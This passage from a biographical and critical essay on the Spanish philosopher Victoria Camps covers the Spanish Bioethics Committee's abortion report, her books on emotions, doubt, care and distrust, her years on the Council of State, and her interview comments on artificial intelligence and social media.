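If all four gynaecologists at a provincial hospital object to performing abortions, the committee's recommendations still require the hospital to provide them, perhaps by hiring a fifth doctor or paying for treatment elsewhere. This partly answers Nombela's complaint, because the hospital has to find the replacement rather than the objecting doctors. But if no fifth doctor will come and the nearest clinic is too far away, either a doctor must act against conscience or a woman must go without an abortion to which she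 is legally entitled, and the nine recommendations do not settle which. Casado held that no objection may prevent the service from being provided.

Nombela also found an inconsistency. The committee denied that institutions have consciences, yet it allowed private hospitals that treat public patients to leave the disputed service out of their contracts, which has the same effect on a woman in that hospital as an institutional objection would.

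The committee gave legislators a specific number of weeks, a view on sixteen-year-olds and a list of rules for objectors. Spain's 2021 euthanasia law and 2023 abortion law both set up registers of objectors, close to what the committee had recommended, although parliament may have reached the idea by itself. Camps described a more modest purpose for a national committee in her preface to the 2011 annual report. She wrote that it should supply material for public debate, and that its internal discussions would be useless if they did nothing for bioethics in the country.

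### The committee after Camps

Deliberation had not brought Nombela and the majority any closer on abortion. The question was decided by a vote, so the result depended on who took part. By the time Camps's term expired, the Popular Party was in power. Its justice minister, Alberto Ruiz-Gallardón, who had been the first to sign the request for her television committee in 1993, was preparing a stricter abortion law.

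The government replaced nine of the twelve members. La Marea's *Un comité de bioética a medida para respaldar la reforma* (2013) accused it of creating a tailor-made committee and counted at least seven members who openly opposed abortion. Nombela and the vice-president, Carlos Alonso Bedate, stayed. According to La Marea, Alonso Bedate had called the 2009 reform ethically unacceptable, although the committee recorded no dissenting vote from him. María Teresa López López became president in February 2013 under BOE's *Orden SSI/418/2013, de 12 de febrero* (2013).

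This time the committee received a formal request for a report on the new bill, in March 2014, and nine of its twelve members approved the text (Comité de Bioética de España, 2014). They called abortion a regrettable reality that should be reduced as far as possible, a position close to the one Camps's committee had started from. The government withdrew the bill that September.

La Marea's charge is plausible, but a conservative could have made a milder version of it in 2008, when a Socialist government chose a former Socialist senator as president. The law already contained a partial remedy, since it provides for replacing half of the members every two years so that no government can easily change the whole committee at once. Nobody applied this rule during Camps's presidency, and all twelve terms ended on the same day. The health ministry has now staggered the terms through BOE's *Orden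 SND/765/2026, de 16 de julio* (2026), which appointed two new members and renewed four for four years and the other six for two, so half of the seats will come up again in 2028.

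## Essay prize, Council of State and recent public views, 2008 to 2026

Camps wrote *El gobierno de las emociones* (2011) ("Governing the emotions") while she presided over the Spanish Bioethics Committee. The book grew out of her postgraduate classes. She begins by asking why moral reasons have so little effect on what people do, and answers that people need to want what is good as well as know what it is.

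Camps uses taxes as an example. One man pays because he fears an inspection and a fine, while his neighbour pays because she thinks it right to redistribute wealth. Both pay the same amount, but he will stop once he thinks nobody is checking. Camps accepts that the threat of a fine helps educate people, but she doesn't think the effect lasts unless they come to feel that the rule is good. In *Virtudes públicas* she had argued that good laws need citizens with the right dispositions. Here she explains that dispositions move people to act because they contain feelings.

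### Anger for the right cause

Philosophers long called the emotions "passions", meaning things a person merely suffers, and many concluded that a wise person should get rid of them. Camps thinks this was a mistake, because someone who feels nothing about an injustice has no motive to do anything about it. She also thinks people can educate their emotions, since they learn from those around them what to be ashamed of and whom to fear, and can learn differently. She attributes the decline of discrimination to people gradually unlearning their disgust at anyone who seemed different.

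In November 2025 Camps was still using Aristotle's point that anyone can get angry, but that it is hard to be angry with the right person, to the right degree and for the right reason. In *La inteligencia artificial nos ayuda, pero también limita nuestra libertad*, an interview for the magazine *Telos*, she told Delgado that people should always reject hatred but that indignation at injustice is good, and she gave Gaza as an example.

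Camps thinks people can govern an emotion without suppressing it, and that they get better at this with practice. As a rough illustration, suppose a man who has waited nine hours with his mother in an emergency department shouts at the nurse. He is right that his mother should not have to wait so long, but the nurse is covering for two colleagues whom the hospital never replaced. If somebody tells him this, he will probably stop being angry with her, because he was angry only while he thought it was her fault. If he suppresses his anger, he takes his mother home and the department stays short of staff. If he directs it at the managers and writes to them, he may get something changed.

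Besides Aristotle, Camps relies on Spinoza and David Hume, though Aristotle alone would have given her most of what she needs. Spinoza distinguished joyful emotions, which increase a person's power to act, from sad ones, which reduce it. Hume held that passions move us to act and reason alone does not, and that a natural sympathy makes us disapprove of harm to other people. The three fit together less easily than she suggests. Hume allowed reason to correct false beliefs but not to choose our ultimate aims, whereas Camps wants us to use reason to judge what deserves admiration. Spinoza classed indignation as a kind of hatred and called it necessarily bad, so it is hard to draw on him to defend righteous anger.

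Camps is also a little unfair to Kant, whom she sees as the high point of an excessively rationalist ethics. Kant thought we have a duty to cultivate our sympathy and should not avoid the places where poor and sick people are. In *Sobre el gobierno de las emociones*, a long review article, Díaz Seijas adds that the Enlightenment had more hedonistic writers, who would have agreed with Camps.

People who fear immigrants also feel strongly and think they are right. They cannot tell from the fear itself that it is misplaced, so the standard for judging it has to come from somewhere else. Camps accepts this, and warns against what the French writer Michel Lacroix calls the "cult of emotion", in which politicians turn to demagogy, advertisers sell "strong sensations", and parents and schools give up rules because they think repression is traumatic. Her theory explains how people come to act on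 a moral belief, but not which beliefs are correct. For that she still needs the principles of justice and human rights that she had defended since 1990.

### Compassion at a distance

Camps (2015) applied the theory to medicine in *El lugar de las emociones en la bioética*. She argues that bioethics began in horror at the Nazi experiments and at the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Fear and indignation led people to demand the right to decide about their own bodies, and doctors came to respect patients' autonomy fairly easily. Equal health care has made much less progress. Camps thinks this is because people feel compassion mainly for those near them, and she points to the Ebola epidemic of 2014. Europeans and Americans who caught the virus flew home for treatment, while Africans died in large numbers, and international organisations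 took an interest only when the disease left Africa.

A simpler explanation is that asking a patient for consent costs a hospital almost nothing, while equal care for everyone is very expensive. The people who would have to pay for that care may resist, however much compassion they feel.

Camps partly allows for this in the same article. She agrees with Hume that states must take charge of justice because sympathy does not reach far enough. She also adopts the French economist Frédéric Lordon's idea that institutions shape what people want, so talking about virtues is not enough to change how they behave. Facebook and Apple had recently offered to pay for female employees to freeze their eggs so they could have children later. An employee who accepts may sincerely want to wait, but her company has helped form that wish, and Camps thinks it did so for its own convenience.

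This partly answers Vargas-Machuca's old complaint that good habits have little effect where power and interests decide what happens. But it creates another difficulty, because people whose desires come from bad institutions are unlikely to demand better ones. Camps's best answer is an example from the financial crisis. She says society began to fight the injustices the crisis had caused once people became indignant about them, so at least some feelings can turn people against the institutions they grew up with.

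### The National Essay Prize and other honours

In 2012, *El gobierno de las emociones* won the National Essay Prize, which the culture ministry gives to a book already in print. The Espasa prize, which *Virtudes públicas* won in 1990, was a separate award from a publishing house.

According to the Fundació Grífols, Camps received the Josep Maria Lladó Prize for freedom of expression and an Andalusian prize for education in 1999, and the Menéndez Pelayo International Prize in 2008. The universities of Huelva and Salamanca have given her honorary doctorates.

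### The Council of State

Under the Spanish constitution, the Council of State is the government's supreme consultative body. Ministers must ask for its opinion on certain matters, including decrees that fill in the details of a law, but they can usually reject the advice. The council's regulations (BOE, 1980) provide for a Permanent Commission and several sections. Each permanent member heads one section and sits on the commission.

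If the health ministry drafts a decree on clinical trials, for example, the council's lawyers examine whether it stays within the law it is meant to implement and prepare an opinion. The section responsible for that ministry discusses the opinion, led by the section's head, and the commission then debates and approves it. A minister who follows the opinion publishes the decree "in agreement with" the council. Otherwise, the minister may say only that the government has "heard" the council, so readers can see that the minister went against its advice.

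Others could therefore again ignore Camps's advice, but this time the government had to ask for it. In 2009, by contrast, she had complained that no public institution consulted her bioethics committee.

Camps joined the Council of State in 2018, taking over its Seventh Section after the section's head, María Teresa Fernández de la Vega, became president of the council. Fernández de la Vega, a former deputy prime minister, had led the section since BOE's *Real Decreto 1367/2010, de 29 de octubre* (2010). La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez presides over swearing in of María Teresa Fernández* (2018) records that on 5 July 2018 she became the first woman to preside over the whole council.

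Permanent members have no fixed term. Camps resigned and left the council on 18 October 2022 under BOE's *Real Decreto 891/2022, de 18 de octubre* (2022), which gives no reason. On the same day, Fernández de la Vega gave up the council's presidency at her own request under BOE's *Real Decreto 890/2022, de 18 de octubre* (2022), and BOE's *Real Decreto 892/2022, de 18 de octubre* (2022) returned her to her old post as head of the Seventh Section.

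Some later biographies are misleading about her membership of the Council of State. In October 2024, UOC still listed it among her posts without mentioning that she had left two years earlier.

### Doubt and care

Camps published *Elogio de la duda* ("In praise of doubt") in 2016. The Spanish sceptics' society ARP-SAPC, whose members had given her a prize in 1998, quoted her as saying that people only half know most things and are often wrong, so they make progress by checking and correcting what they think. She does not claim that knowledge is impossible. Like Montaigne, she recommends stepping back from a first impulse before acting on it.

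People can also use doubt dishonestly, as tobacco companies did when they spent decades telling smokers that the science was unsettled. Camps's account can handle this case, because she wants people to correct their views when the evidence goes against them, which the companies never intended to do. She also doesn't doubt everything equally, since she never suggested reopening the question of slavery.

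Camps published a book on happiness in 2019 and *Tiempo de cuidados* ("A time for care") in 2021. During the pandemic, governments had discovered that they could not do without nurses, cleaners and home helps, many of whom earned very little. Camps drew on the ethics of care, which began with the American psychologist Carol Gilligan. In 1982 Gilligan criticised theories of moral development that ranked people highest if they reasoned from abstract principles of justice. She had found that many women thought first about who needed help and how to avoid abandoning anyone, and she denied that this was less mature.

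Camps argues that care matters as much as justice and that everyone should share it, including men and public institutions. This view improves on her early chapter about "the genius of women", because she no longer makes attention to others depend on women's separate history. It also covers people her idea of solidarity did not describe well. A man with dementia, for example, needs somebody every day and most nights, possibly for ten years, which is much more than occasional help from a neighbour who brings bread while the lift is broken.

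If such a man has two sons and a daughter, all three may sincerely believe that they should share the work. The daughter often ends up doing it because she earns the least, so the family loses the least income when she gives up her job. A paid carer or a place in a good day centre would probably help her more than a change in her brothers' attitudes. Camps wants the state to provide these services, and her appeal to a shared duty is strongest as a reason for the brothers to pay the taxes that fund them.

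### Distrust and two kinds of liberty

In 2025 Camps published *La sociedad de la desconfianza* ("The society of distrust"), which, according to Ara (2025), came out of her reflections after the pandemic. She had already devoted a chapter to lack of trust in 2011. She told Delgado that people now trust their families and friends and very little else, because institutions and large companies such as banks and electricity suppliers do not meet their expectations.

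If Camps is right about the banks, though, customers who distrust them are well informed. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that we should place trust in people and institutions that deserve it, rather than try to increase trust in general. Camps would have to agree, since she blames the institutions for part of the problem. She blames individuals for the rest because, in her view, free people have not learned to limit themselves.

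She explains this failure by distinguishing negative from positive liberty, a distinction Isaiah Berlin made famous in 1958. Berlin defined negative liberty as freedom from interference and positive liberty as being one's own master. For Camps, negative liberty is the freedom to do whatever the law allows, which she had already criticised in *Paradojas del individualismo*. People have positive liberty, in her sense, when they also consider how to become better and how to improve society.

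Her definition of positive liberty is stricter than Berlin's. A banker who coolly decides to devote his life to getting rich, and never wavers, is arguably his own master, but Camps would not say that he has positive liberty. It might be clearer to say that he is free and uses his freedom badly. Camps doesn't put it that way because she doubts how far people choose such lives. She told Delgado that the consumer economy reaches everywhere and that nobody has to teach children to consume, because they start as soon as they understand what money is worth. She also said that people make few real decisions and accept whatever somebody offers them as a new need.

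Berlin feared that rulers would claim to know what people's better selves wanted and force them to do it in the name of freedom. Camps mostly avoids this danger because she wants people to limit themselves. She told Delgado that religion used to teach self-control by condemning even the desire for forbidden things, and that nothing has replaced it in that role. She does not want the old prohibitions back, but she proposes no precise replacement. Her usual answer is parents, teachers and good company, but she thinks consumer society has weakened them.

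She is less consistent about public insults. Asked where free expression ends and hate speech begins, she first said that context always matters and that people should above all regulate themselves. She then complained that politicians say whatever they like in parliament because no law forbids it, and concluded that society should set more limits from outside. Self-regulation and outside limits can coexist, as they did for the television channels she had once helped to regulate. But she does not say whether she means parliamentary rules, which a parliament can use to discipline its members, or a law against insults, which would apply to everyone, including people who are rude to a minister for good reasons.

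### Artificial intelligence and social media

Camps has commented on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly in interviews. In October 2024, before a conference on digital health, she told UOC that she worried most about uses that threaten privacy, discriminate or spread misinformation. She thought medical records were fairly easy to protect because hospitals can encrypt them. She was more critical of streaming platforms, which record the series she watches and build a profile of her for their own benefit without asking permission.

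She also asked whether medical AI does more for the professional or for the patient, a question she said people rarely ask. A program that writes up a consultation may save a doctor five minutes, but the patient benefits only if the doctor uses that time to listen or the clinic uses it to shorten the queue.

Camps advised people to avoid catastrophic thinking about AI. She said that it had so far done only what people programmed it to do, and that it could not be very creative without awareness or feelings. The first claim was already misleading in 2024, because developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of data and cannot fully predict what they will do. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 undercut her claim about creativity. That September, Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major problems. These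 results do not show whether she was right that AI lacks awareness.

In November 2025, Camps told Delgado that AI was progress for humanity, citing fast calculation, medical diagnosis and treatment. But she said it also limits our freedom by imposing its own way of doing things. Her example was a website that allows only one way of searching, which she thinks affects how people learn. This is a rather weak example, because paper forms and telephone menus also impose a procedure. The streaming platform is a better one, because it influences what a viewer wants to watch next, and Camps's idea of positive liberty depends on people examining what they want.

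She asked governments and international bodies to regulate AI, and individuals to regulate their own use of it. She does not use social media and suggested that it might be best for others not to either, mentioning professionals she knows who have never had a mobile phone. An emeritus professor can do without these more easily than a courier who gets his shifts through an app, or a girl of fifteen whose whole class makes its plans in a group chat. If only the girl leaves the chat, she misses the plans. Her parents would do better to reach an agreement with the other parents, or to ask the school for a rule that covers the whole class.
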